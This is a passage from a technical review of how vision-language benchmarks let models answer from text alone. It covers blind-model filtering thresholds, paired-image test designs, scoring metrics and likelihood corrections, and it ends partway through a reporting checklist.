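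The number of models that must answer a question correctly without the image before it is removed should depend on how easy the question is to guess. For most open-ended datasets, Joshi and colleagues removed a question if even one model got it right. For four-option questions, they describe a threshold of more than a quarter of the models (at least seven of the 27). This was meant to allow for guessing, but it is too low. If 27 models guessed independently among four options, at least seven would be right on 53% of the questions, so the filter would discard about half of a sound set. Removing a question only when at least 13 models get it right would reduce that loss to less than 1%. Real models often share preferences or refuse to answer without an image, so the actual loss could be higher or lower.

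The 72% figure for general questions has a similar weakness. Almost all of these questions come from VQA-v2, where a question was removed if even one model answered it correctly. VQA-v2 contains many yes/no questions, and among 27 models, at least one will often answer "yes" and another "no", so the question is removed whatever the correct answer is. The figure therefore reflects how strict the filter is, and probably overstates how much the text reveals.

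### The 2026 audit of MMStar

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well MMStar's filtering had worked by running InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano on all 1,500 questions with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the three models' combined accuracy was the same with and without the image.

Some of these ties are bound to happen by chance. For instance, if all three models fail a question with the image, the result is a tie whenever they also fail without it. To estimate how often this happens, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times, keeping the three models' results together. On average, 17.0% of the questions were tied after shuffling, and no shuffle reached the observed 20.2%. Chance doesn't explain the difference of 3.2 points, or about 48 questions.

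The text does not necessarily give away the answers to these 48 questions. On 164 of the 303 tied questions, all three models were wrong both times, perhaps because the questions were too hard or the official answers were wrong. All three were right without the image on only 26. Even some of those correct answers may have been luck, since three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 23 of 1,500 four-option questions.

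The pattern across subjects suggests that knowledge plays a part. The excess over chance was 7.5 points in science and technology and 6.6 in mathematics, but zero in coarse perception, where the questions ask about the overall scene. The overall excess may be too low because gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions without images. Excluding that model raises the excess to 7.7 points. MMStar therefore seems to have lost most but not all of its text shortcuts.

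Deleting all 303 questions would mostly remove questions that the models can't answer at all. Human reviewers should look at such questions first. Degtiarev and colleagues also list 134 questions on which every model that gave a readable answer chose the same wrong option, and these may be mislabeled.

### What else deletion costs

A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. Reducing VSI-Bench from 5,130 to 2,362 questions makes the standard error of a score about 47% larger, so small differences between models become harder to detect.

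Deletion can also leave a benchmark with mostly unusual scenes. DatBench's filter caught the question "What color is the toilet?", which a model can answer with "white" from general knowledge. If the builder removes every white toilet, only the coloured ones remain, so the benchmark no longer tests whether a model recognises an ordinary bathroom, and a model can do better by avoiding the most likely answer. The same could happen in VSI-Bench when the filters remove objects of typical size.

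The choice of items to remove is also partly arbitrary. Brown and colleagues pruned with two different probes, a language model that removed 200 questions and a random forest that removed 1,000. Only 68 questions were on both lists, so whether an item is removed may depend as much on the probe as on the item.

### When to rewrite an item

Rewriting is the better choice when the photograph is useful and the foil is the problem. SWAG and HellaSwag, two tests in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, replaced wrong answers that a classifier could easily reject. The builder of a foil test can do the same by writing several foils for each caption. In the SugarCrepe example, one cell had 40 items and its mirror had 10. If 15 of the 40 had a spare foil that moved them to the mirror cell, the builder could have 25 items in each cell without losing any.

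Items from rare classes are also worth rewriting rather than discarding. A builder may have plenty of photographs that show two objects but only 36 that show seven, and discarding half of those 36 would leave too few.

For multiple-choice questions, the builder can remove the options and ask for an open answer. When Joshi and colleagues did this with AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, the average accuracy of their 27 models fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Removing the options stops models from guessing among them or using clues in their wording, but it also makes the task itself harder. This method doesn't work for questions such as "Which of the following…?", which make no sense without the options.

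Making the answer open-ended also doesn't help if the question never needed the image. One AI2D question asks how many stages a mosquito's development has, and a model that knows the answer is four can ignore the diagram. The builder could instead ask about something that only this diagram shows, such as which stage is at the top left. A question from another dataset asks how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30. The text contains the whole problem, so the builder should delete the question.

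Rewording can't help when the objects hardly vary in size, like the dishwashers in VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues suggest dropping such categories or, where sizes do vary, choosing a wider range of examples. They did not compare deletion with rewriting, which they leave to future work. SUREON's blind score dropped after its builders replaced the wrong answers, which suggests that rewriting can work. Every rewritten item needs another human check, and the whole set then needs another blind test.

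## Pairing images so that one text preference cannot win

Every repair so far has changed or removed text, but a new blind model may still exploit a clue in the remaining text. The builder can instead leave the text alone and add a second image for which the foil is true. Suppose one photograph shows a cup on a table and another shows a cup under a table. Both come with the sentences "The cup is on the table" and "The cup is under the table", so each sentence is the caption of one photograph and the foil for the other.

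### Why a blind model fails

A blind model receives the same two sentences both times, so a fixed preference makes it right about one photograph and wrong about the other, as with BERT on the reused texts in *EViL-Probe*. It gets exactly 50% of the individual choices right, but scores 0% if an item counts as passed only when both choices are right. A blind model that instead varies its answers, picking "on" with probability p each time, gets both photographs right with probability p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

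This design also balances the combinations of words that a builder can't balance by counting. Each sentence is a caption once and a foil once, so the total variation distance between captions and foils is zero for whole sentences as well as for single words. Wedding cakes usually appear alone, but each photograph of one cake is paired with a photograph of several, so always choosing the sentence about one cake is right for only one image in each pair. The builder can also keep a photograph of a white toilet that a filter would have deleted, as long as it is paired with a photograph of a coloured one.

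Scoring images in pairs reveals fixed text preferences that average accuracy can hide. On What's Up, a test of spatial relations between two objects, Delisle and Perona found that CLIP picks the right caption for 92.2% of images where the answer is "on" but only 22.3% where it is "under". The 57% average could be mistaken for a weak ability to see where things are, but CLIP scores only 2.2% when it has to match both images and both captions correctly.

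### Text, image and group scores

The usual scoring rules for paired items come from Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. The model gives each of the four combinations of image and caption a score for how well they match. For the cups, the scores might be:

| | "on the table" | "under the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with the cup on the table | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Photograph with the cup under the table | 0.25 | 0.27 |

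An item passes the text score if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. This item passes, because 0.30 is higher than 0.28 in the first row and 0.27 is higher than 0.25 in the second. To pass the image score, each caption must score higher with its own image than with the other image. The item fails this test because, in the second column, the wrong photograph scores 0.28 and the right one scores 0.27. The group score requires passing both, so the item fails that too.

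If all four scores are random, each comparison has a 50% chance of being correct. The text score requires two correct comparisons that share no scores, so chance is 25%, as it is for the image score. The group score requires both correct combinations to score higher than both wrong ones. Any of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two, and only one pair is correct, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

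*Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) instead gives the group chance as about 6.3%, which is 25% times 25%. That would be correct if the text and image scores were independent, but they use the same four numbers. A random model that passes the text score also passes the image score two times out of three, so the group chance is about 16.7%. A group score of 10% is above the paper's figure but below the correct one.

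### From VQA v2 to NaturalBench

Goyal and colleagues used paired images to build VQA v2, a balanced version of the first VQA dataset. For each question, annotators looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. VQA v2 contains about 1.1 million combinations of image and question.

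The pairing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, the annotators found no suitable photograph, and in about 9% of cases the ten new answers agreed with the old one. A text-only model still scored 67.01% on yes/no questions, although such a model can't exceed 50% on perfect pairs. Unpaired questions probably explain part of this. They are also the ones where a text preference works best, as when no neighbouring photograph showed a banana that wasn't yellow. The scoring rule also contributes, because it gives credit for answers that only some of the ten people gave.

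Even so, the pairs showed how often models ignored the difference between two images. One model trained on the original data gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of the pairs and was right about both in only 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, it gave the same answer in 49.4% and was right about both in 17.7%.

Winoground applied the idea to captions. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". They then searched a stock-photo library for matching images. People reached a group score of 85.5%. The best model Thrush and colleagues tested reached 14.5%, below chance.

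*NaturalBench* (2024) finds pairs with less work by searching photo collections for two captioned images that CLIP or a similar model matched to the wrong captions. Such images tend to look alike. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two images, and two annotators checked each answer. The English part has 7,600 image-question combinations, with two images and two questions in each group. A model passes a group only if all four answers are right. Random guessing would pass 6.3% of groups, because the four guesses are independent.

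The builders also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers, without images. The model then scored no better than chance on the other half, although the same procedure had raised its scores well above chance on six earlier benchmarks.

Newer models score much higher on these tests than models from 2022 did. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1 on Winoground. On NaturalBench, o3 scored 55.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.3%, compared with 92.1% for people. All three models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 probably score higher.

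### What scores below chance mean

A model that ranks the same photograph higher whatever the caption says fails the image score every time. It can therefore score below chance without having learned less than a model that guesses at random. Thrush and colleagues saw signs of this on Winoground items whose two images come from the same photo series, where most models had a group score of 0%.

The cup example shows how such a preference can hide correct information. The first photograph scores higher on average than the second (0.29 against 0.26), and this offset gives it the higher score in both columns. Comparing the sum of the two correct combinations (0.57) with the sum of the two wrong ones (0.53) removes the offset and any fixed preference for one of the captions, since each photograph and each caption appears once in each sum. Zhu and colleagues call this criterion the group matching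 score.

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, applied the same comparison to CLIP's failures on Winoground's image score. In 213 of 355 failures (60%), the correct combinations had the higher sum, and CLIP failed only because of the offset between the images. They also removed the part shared by the two captions from each image's representation. This left every choice between captions unchanged and raised CLIP's group score from 9% to 31%, the same as its text score.

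These gains look larger than they are because the chance levels rise too. A model that guesses gets the sums right half the time, and if its offsets are large, about half of the items it fails on the image score will still have the correct sum. CLIP gets the sums right on 64.5% of all items, clearly but only modestly above 50%. The corrected group score of 31% has a chance level of 25%, not 16.7%.

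The same caution applies to GPT-4.1's score of 91.38% on Winoground with the matching criterion, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result to surpass human performance. The human score of 85.5% comes from people who judged one image with one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together. The matching criterion also requires knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, which a user with a single photograph wouldn't know.

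The comparison is still useful as a diagnostic because it separates a preference for one answer from a failure to see the difference between the images. On NaturalBench, GPT-4o answered a question correctly for both images 65.0% of the time. This rose to 94.0% when the researchers adjusted its threshold for each question so that it had to give different answers to the two images. Guessing under that constraint would score 50%. Most of GPT-4o's errors therefore came from favouring one answer, such as "yes", rather than from failing to tell the images apart.

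Fixed text preferences also explain why the same scoring method can do well on an unpaired test and badly on a paired one. BLIP's likelihood scores are nearly perfect on ARO, where absurd foils get low scores, but poor on Winoground. Lin and colleagues improved the Winoground results by dividing the likelihood of a caption given the image by its likelihood without a meaningful image.

### Items that are hard for other reasons

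A balanced item can still test the wrong skill. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) labelled all 400 Winoground items and found that only 171 directly test how words combine. In 38 items, a decisive detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background, and CLIP's group score on these is 0%. Other items depend on knowing that lizards are cold-blooded or on reading French. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), citing the same research, reports that 19.5% of items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text.

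Some captions also fit both images, and only comparing the images shows which one fits better. A model that scores each image-caption pair separately can fail these items even if each score is reasonable.

Diwan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models' failures are real, because CLIP also does poorly on the 171 straightforward items. It beats chance on all three scores only on items that don't really test composition, such as those that break up a compound like "banana split". In a separate retrieval test, CLIP ranked the right photograph in its top ten out of 800 for 81.3% of the captions, but LXMERT did so for only 26.5%. LXMERT evidently has trouble recognizing what is in these photographs, so its Winoground score is weak evidence of how it handles word order.

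### Recognizable generated images

An image generator can supply the second image when no photograph exists. For *BiVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) used one to generate four images for each SugarCrepe foil. Annotators picked the best image and removed the item if that image also fit the original caption. Results on the remaining 2,933 items are some of the clearest evidence that pairing exposes text preferences. Open CapPa, a captioning model, scored 90.6% on SugarCrepe. If its error rate were the same for both images in a pair, it would choose the right caption for both at least 81% of the time, but its score on this text measure was 57.7%. CLIP's text score was 75.8%, about the same as its 76.6% on SugarCrepe. Miranda and colleagues attribute CapPa's drop to its language bias.

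However, in this design the photograph always goes with the human-written caption and the generated image with the machine-written foil. A model that recognized generated images and machine-written text could match them with each other and pass every item without comparing their content. Miranda and colleagues gave all captions the same capitalization and final punctuation to remove one clue to which were machine-written. They also report experiments in which telling synthetic from natural material was not enough to do well.

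A general preference for one kind of image would lower scores instead. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, on 427 pairs from a training set with generated foil images. Its text score was 75.4% and its image score 9.1%, so it usually preferred the same image for both captions. The image's origin can't be the only cause of such preferences, because the image score was still only 8% to 16% when the same software had rendered both images.

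The most direct remedy is to make both images the same way. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes regenerating the unaltered images with the image model that produced the altered ones. A builder can then check the images with the image-only classifiers that He and Chen used for unanswerable questions. If one classifier can tell original from altered images and another can tell original from altered captions, a model can pass by combining the two clues, so careful wording still matters in a paired test.

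### What the second image costs

The table shows how five benchmarks obtained their pairs and how many candidates they lost.

| Benchmark | Source of the second image | Size | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 24 similar photographs | 1.1 million image-question combinations | No match for 22% of questions |
| Winoground | Experts' search of a photo library | 400 items | – |
| NaturalBench | Photographs that models confuse | 7,600 image-question combinations (English) | About 800 of 2,000 pairs from its first source |
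| BiVLC | Drawn from the foil | 2,933 items | 61% of candidates |
| CompoSET | Edited from the first image | 1,776 items | 22% of edits |

Producing an image is now cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 4,396 successful edits for about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan each, although these were for training data. Its instructions to the model that plans the edits would also suit a test builder. The model must pick a wrong answer that one local change can make true, and reject any edit that leaves two plausible answers.

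Most of the effort goes into checking. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that only 110 of 302 candidate counting images (36%) were acceptable. Software can do part of the checking. The method in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that should change, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside.

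### Editing one detail of the scene

In most paired benchmarks, the two images show different scenes, so a model may succeed by using the setting instead of the detail being tested. For example, it might choose "under the table" because more of the floor is visible. Delisle and Perona found that about 97% of the pixels differ between the two images of a pair in Winoground, BiVLC and NaturalBench. In their own benchmark, CompoSET, only one detail changes, such as the colour of a tin, and an average of 8% of the pixels differ.

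Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, models like CLIP that turn images and captions into separate lists of numbers and compare them. The best one had a group score of 13.9%, below the chance level of 16.7%, but scored 49.5% on BiVLC. They conclude that the apparent progress of dual encoders is largely an artifact of earlier benchmarks.

Part of the difference may come from how hard the changes are to see, since CompoSET's scenes contain about 21 objects on average, compared with 5 or 6 in Winoground and BiVLC. A comparison within CompoSET avoids this problem. The encoders score between 17% and 52% when an edit gives one object a new colour, but 21 of the 22 score below 6% when it swaps the colours of two objects. They evidently detect a colour more easily than they match it to the right object.

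Delisle and Perona interpret the scores below 6% as a systematic preference for the wrong assignment of colours. A fixed preference for one caption would also produce such scores. The encoders represent the two images of a pair almost identically, so they may rank the captions the same way for both, much as a blind model would. Counting how often the correct combination has a higher sum than the wrong one would distinguish these explanations. A share well below 50% would indicate a preference for the wrong assignment, and a share near 50% would indicate no usable information.

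The benchmark also tests whether training on altered captions helps when the image changes. NegCLIP, which was trained this way and did well on older tests, scored 7.0%. The CLIP model with the same patch size scored 4.4%, so the training may have helped a little. Delisle and Perona instead compare NegCLIP with a CLIP model that scored 7.8%, but that model uses smaller image patches and was trained on different data. On BiVLC, NegCLIP's group score was 58.8%, slightly below the 61.0% of a CLIP model fine-tuned on ordinary COCO captions, so the altered captions themselves may have contributed little, as on SugarCrepe.

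Models that look at the image again for each question can do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5% on 200 of the items, choosing between two captions or two images each time. This shows that the edits are often visible and the test isn't impossible. A search engine that relies on dual encoders doesn't get this benefit, because it processes each image once, stores the result and compares it with every later query. If the stored result doesn't include which tin is red, no later comparison can recover it. A larger model can recover it by looking at each candidate image again, but this takes much more computation per search.

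The scores from the two methods aren't directly comparable because their chance levels differ. A model that guesses separately on each of the four choices passes 6.3% of the items, compared with a chance level of 16.7% for the dual encoders. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%, so they may have some ability. Both models tended to favour one answer position, so Delisle and Perona used both orders of the answers.

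### Several captions and foils for one image

In their audit, Udandarao and colleagues recommend an easier design to build, which keeps one image and adds more text. With two true captions and two foils, a model passes if it ranks both captions above both foils. Random ranking passes 1/6 of the time, the same rate as with paired images.

Adding more foils for the same image leaves text shortcuts in place, as ARO's word-order tests show. It also doesn't reveal whether a blind model has a fixed preference for one sentence, because there is no second image for which that sentence would be wrong. Paired items include that second image, so a blind model with a fixed preference passes none of them.

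Photo collections already contain many counterparts that differ in the number of objects, their colour or whether an object is present, so a builder doesn't always need to pay for new images. For instance, the crossed counting test has photographs of seven objects and of eight, and those that show the same kind of object can share two captions. Generated images are most useful for relations that people rarely photograph, such as a cup under a table.

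Several foils per image are still worthwhile when each has its own edited image. CompoSET has about 22 foils per scene, and nearly 95% of the variation in how often models pass is between edits of the same scene, so a test with one foil per scene would miss most of it.

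## Scoring models and reporting what the image contributed

Even on a well-balanced test, a single accuracy figure can be misleading. The usual metrics can give conflicting results for the same model on the same items, and none of them directly measures how much the image contributed.

### What each metric hides

The table shows results for six models on VALSE's 851 plurality items. The first three rows come from Parcalabescu and colleagues. The others come from *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), which tested newer chat-style models. Accuracy, captions accepted and foils rejected refer to the judging task, in which the model sees one sentence at a time.

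| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy | Captions accepted | Foils rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 61.2% | 50.3% | 98.5% | 2.1% | 54.1% |
| LXMERT | 64.4% | 55.1% | 68.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% |
| 12-in-1 | 72.4% | 62.0% | 90.7% | 33.4% | 67.4% |
| BakLLaVA | 78% | 50% | 0% | 100% | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 71% | 52% | 98% | 6% | – |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 87% | 72% | 90% | 55% | – |

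ViLBERT accepts about 838 of the captions and rejects only about 18 of the foils, so it gets 856 of 1,702 judgements right, or 50.3%. Random guessing would score about the same, so the accuracy alone doesn't show that ViLBERT accepts almost every caption and foil.

VALSE calls the shares of captions accepted and foils rejected "precisions" and reports the lower one as a warning sign. (Precision normally means the share of accepted sentences that are true, which for ViLBERT would be about 50%.) The lower share shows that ViLBERT has a problem, but not whether it accepts or rejects too many sentences. BakLLaVA, which rejects every sentence, scores 0% on this measure, close to the 2.1% for ViLBERT, which accepts nearly every sentence.

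ViLBERT's pairwise accuracy of 61.2% is more than six standard errors above chance, so its scores contain some information about which sentence is correct. But it would accept nearly all of the foils if it scored each one without the correct sentence beside it, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

AUROC here is how often a random caption outscores a random foil, usually from a different item. ViLBERT's AUROC is only 54.1%, presumably because its scores vary a lot between images. That variation doesn't matter when comparing two sentences for the same image. A stricter threshold for accepting sentences would hardly help, given the low AUROC. If caption and foil scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 53%.

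The pairwise scores of the older and newer models are not directly comparable. The older models score each sentence separately, while the newer ones receive both in one prompt and choose between them. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model that sees both sentences can compare their wording directly and use any clue in it.

The right metric depends on the use. A search tool that ranks candidate captions needs good pairwise accuracy, but a tool that checks one caption at a time needs to accept true captions and reject false ones. A general benchmark should report all three figures.

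The builder also has to decide how to count ties. VALSE's formula counts a tie as correct, but the note under its results requires the caption to score strictly higher. This hardly matters for scores with many decimals. But if a model rates each sentence from 1 to 5 and gives every sentence a 4, it scores 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second. Counting each tie as half correct gives 50%.

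### Limits of the vision-blind gap

None of these metrics separates the image's contribution from the text's. The vision-blind gap is the simplest way to try, but it can overstate or understate what the image contributed.

A high blind score doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. If a model correctly guesses that a toilet is white without seeing it, the gap between its scores with and without the image is zero, whether it then reads the colour from the picture or guesses again. You can distinguish these cases only with an image that contradicts the guess, such as one of a green toilet.

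A model can also score only slightly above the blind language models because its vision is weak. On the plurality items, CLIP beats them by only a few points, while 12-in-1 beats them by about 20.

The size of the gap also depends on how much room the blind score leaves. BLIP's scores in Lin and colleagues illustrate this. On ARO's shuffled COCO captions, BLIP scores 98.6% with noise images and 99.4% with the real ones, a gap of 0.8 points. On VL-CheckList's attributes, it goes from 58.7% to 78.7%, a gap of 20 points. One can instead divide the gap by the largest gap possible:

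share of remaining errors removed = (score with image − blind score) / (100% − blind score)

This gives 57% for ARO and 48% for VL-CheckList, so the image helped about equally with the items that text alone did not resolve. ARO has so few of these items that its figure is imprecise, which is a good reason not to use ARO to measure vision.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* that the gap between scores with and without the image also depends too much on which models the tester chooses. One of their examples is a question about numbered points on a graph of a nerve impulse. Nobody can answer it without the graph, but models that are bad at reading charts fail it even with the graph, so the image looks useless.

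The SRCoD method compares how models score with no input, the image alone, the text alone, and both. Suppose that a group of models gets an item right 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time in these conditions. The vision-blind gap, which is the difference between the text alone and both, is 30 points. Compared with no input, the text alone raises the score by 35 points and the image alone by only 5, so the image helps mainly in combination with the text.

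SRCoD adjusts such comparisons for the models' abilities and combines them with a separate estimate of where the evidence in each item lies. To test it, the researchers had people label 3,000 items by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. SRCoD agreed with these labels better than raw differences in accuracy did.

### Measuring influence instead of accuracy

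A gap in accuracy also misses cases where the image changes the answer from one wrong option to another. MM-SHAP, an earlier method by Parcalabescu and Frank, avoids this by measuring how strongly each part of the input affects the probability of the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The method cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token, like the tokens of the text. It then estimates each token's Shapley value, which is the average change in the answer's probability when that token joins different combinations of the other tokens. The text share is

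text share = sum of absolute text values / sum of all absolute values

Suppose two text tokens have the values 0.25 and −0.05, and two image patches have 0.15 and −0.05. The absolute values add up to 0.30 for the text and 0.20 for the image, so the text share is 60%. If the answer has several tokens, the method rescales the values for each answer token and then averages them. It also sets the number of patches to roughly match the length of the text, so that neither input dominates just by having more tokens.

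Earlier work with MM-SHAP found that older models either relied fairly evenly on image and text or leaned towards one of them. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to four newer models and found that, on questions from VQA, the text's share of the total contribution ranged from 85% (mPLUG-Owl3) to 97% (LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral). When the models explained their answers, this share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points.

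A text share of 85% doesn't mean the model answered 85% of the questions from the text. The question determines what the model should look for, so changing it can change the answer completely even if the model reads the image well. On VALSE's existence items, mPLUG-Owl3's answers had a text share of at least 85%, but it judged 95% of the single sentences correctly. It could hardly have done that without the photographs, so a small image share can evidently be decisive.

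The text share doesn't track text shortcuts closely either. It was higher on a balanced version of the question set GQA than on the original, even though the balanced version has weaker language biases. The method also adds up absolute values, so a patch that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right one.

MM-SHAP is therefore more useful for comparing how a model behaves on similar prompts than for deciding whether a benchmark needs its images. It also takes a lot of computation. Parcalabescu and Frank used 100 random items from each dataset.

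### Correcting scores for common sentences

A model that can estimate the probability of a sentence can be used to score captions. Lin and colleagues did this with BLIP, scoring each caption by P(text | image), the probability that BLIP would generate the caption given the image. This score favours common sentences, so they derived a correction.

They start from the probability that a text is the right one in the test. For a fixed image, Bayes' rule gives

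P_test(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P_test(text)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The key assumption is that P(image | text) is the same in training and in the test. White ducks look the same in both, even if captions mention them more often in one. Applying Bayes' rule to the training data gives

P(image | text) ∝ P_train(text | image) / P_train(text)

Putting this into the first line gives

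P_test(text | image) ∝ P_train(text | image) × P_test(text) / P_train(text)

The model's score therefore needs correcting by how much more common the text is in the test than in training. The tester rarely knows P_test(text), so Lin and colleagues assume that it is proportional to P_train(text) raised to the power 1 − α, with α between 0 and 1. The corrected score is then

P(text | image) / P(text)^α

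The raw score (α = 0) is right when common sentences are as common in the test as in training. Setting α = 1 is appropriate when every sentence is equally likely to be correct before the model sees the image, and the correction then removes the full effect of familiarity.

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of people posing in a kitchen. The foil says that they are cooking, which is a more common thing to write about people in kitchens. With invented probabilities, all in the same units, the calculation looks like this:

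| Caption | P(text given image) | P(text) | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are posing in a kitchen | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People are cooking in a kitchen | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 2 |

The raw score is higher for "cooking". But the photograph makes "posing" four times as likely as before and "cooking" only twice as likely, so the fully corrected score is higher for "posing". The order changes when 6 / 3^α falls below 4, which happens when α is above log 1.5 / log 3, about 0.37.

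One can estimate P(text) by averaging the model's probability for the text over many training images. Lin and colleagues found that one to three random-noise images work about as well. They also average the log-probabilities over the tokens, as in the normalised likelihood, so their scores only approximate the probabilities in the derivation.

### When the correction is fair

The table shows how the correction changed BLIP's scores. EqBen is another test with paired images. The Winoground and EqBen rows give text scores, for which chance is 25%.

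| Test | α = 0 | α = 1 | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, shuffled Flickr30K captions | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.5% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 93.3% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 91.0% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| SugarCrepe, added | 91.0% | 85.9% | 97.4% |
| Winoground | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.6% |
| EqBen | 9.6% | 19.8% | 19.8% |

On ARO, the full correction lowers the score by 55 points because the model can no longer reject scrambled sentences for being unlikely. On Winoground and EqBen, it helps because each sentence is right for one image and wrong for the other. Lin and colleagues present SugarCrepe as a case where removing the preference for common sentences helps, but only a partial correction does, and the full one lowers all three SugarCrepe scores.

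The correction is fair if the tester can justify α without looking at the results. In a perfectly paired test, each sentence is correct exactly half the time, so α = 1 follows from the design. In a tool that suggests captions for ordinary photographs, common sentences are correct more often, which is a reason to keep α near 0. Lin and colleagues also found that the correction can improve accuracy on BLIP's own training data. This suggests that the model scores common sentences too high, so some correction may be justified even for ordinary photographs.

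Tuning α on items from the benchmark is harder to defend. For Winoground and EqBen, Lin and colleagues chose the best α on a random half of the items, measured the score on the other half, and repeated this ten times. This keeps the tuning and scoring items separate, but both halves have the same kind of foils, so the tuned α can still reflect whether this benchmark's foils are unusually implausible. On ARO, the choice of α can change the score by up to 55 points. A user checking a caption has no set of foils for tuning α.

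The correction also affects only the choice between sentences. When the model chooses between two images for one caption, P(text) is the same for both and cancels out. Lin and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, where the full correction raised the Winoground text score from 36.3% to 44.3% and left the image score at 37.0%.

Correcting a model's score leaves the text shortcut in the benchmark, where other models can still use it. Test builders should treat the corrected score as information about the model and publish it next to the raw score.

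### No-image controls in 2026

Recent benchmarks differ widely in how much models can answer without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran five small commercial and open models on 18 benchmarks without the images, with eight attempts per question. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D's diagram questions and 51.2% on MMMU, about the same as GPT-4o's blind score on MMMU's multiple-choice questions. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by contrast, GPT-6-astra's score drops from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images and videos.

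Part of this contrast comes from that benchmark's free-form answers, which are hard to guess. In the blind run, the model was also prompted not to guess if it lacked information, so some of its failures may be refusals. It would probably have scored higher if it had been free to guess.

The blind successes look like luck. GPT-6-astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 all three times. It succeeded mostly on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. A few questions contained clues to the answer. One mentioned a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly answered that a flood had caused it, then described uprooted trees that it couldn't have seen.

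Reporting how often the model succeeds on repeated attempts is an easy way to separate luck from clues in the text, since only a clue should help every time.

Yuan and colleagues also show how much such questions can inflate scores. They removed questions that the five models mostly answered correctly without the image (40.7% of the total), then questions that nearly all models got right with the image, and finally faulty questions. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, and by 32.6 points on questions that need expert knowledge. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). A leaderboard with many questions that can be answered without the image may therefore rank models correctly but still greatly overstate what they can do with images. It is unclear how much of the drop came from removing those questions, because removing questions that are easy with the image also lowers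 the average.

### Rewriting the question

Another way to test reliance on the text is to keep the image and change the question. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. It based three of them on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and wrote the fourth from the image alone.

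All eleven models did worse on the new questions, and worst on those written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9% on these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64.6% to 31.6%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. The images stay the same, so Singla and colleagues attribute the drop to how much each wording lets a model answer from memory.

Their blind scores don't support this explanation. Without the images, the six models they tested scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions. A score with the image is the blind score plus the vision-blind gap, so the loss of text clues can explain at most 9 of the 39.8 points that Phi-4 lost. The other 30 or more points come from a smaller gap, so the model gained less from the image on the new questions.

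The new questions were probably just harder. Claude rated the original questions about 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty and the image-only ones 4.07. Gemini wrote the image-only questions, and human reviewers still had to correct 42.8% of the answers it supplied for them.

Singla and colleagues found that worked examples, which were simpler questions about the same image with their correct answers, raised accuracy by up to 18.5 points. They conclude that the models had failed to assemble the visual evidence, but some of the gain may come from reading the answers in the examples.

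Holding the image fixed is still useful in a foil test. The builder could reword the caption and the foil without making them harder, for example by changing "The cup is on the table" to "The table has a cup on it", and count how often the model's choice changes. Measuring the blind score for each wording would show whether a change in accuracy comes from the text or from the use of the image.

### A reporting checklist

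A report on a foil test should give:

- pairwise accuracy, the shares of captions accepted and foils rejected, and the rule for ties
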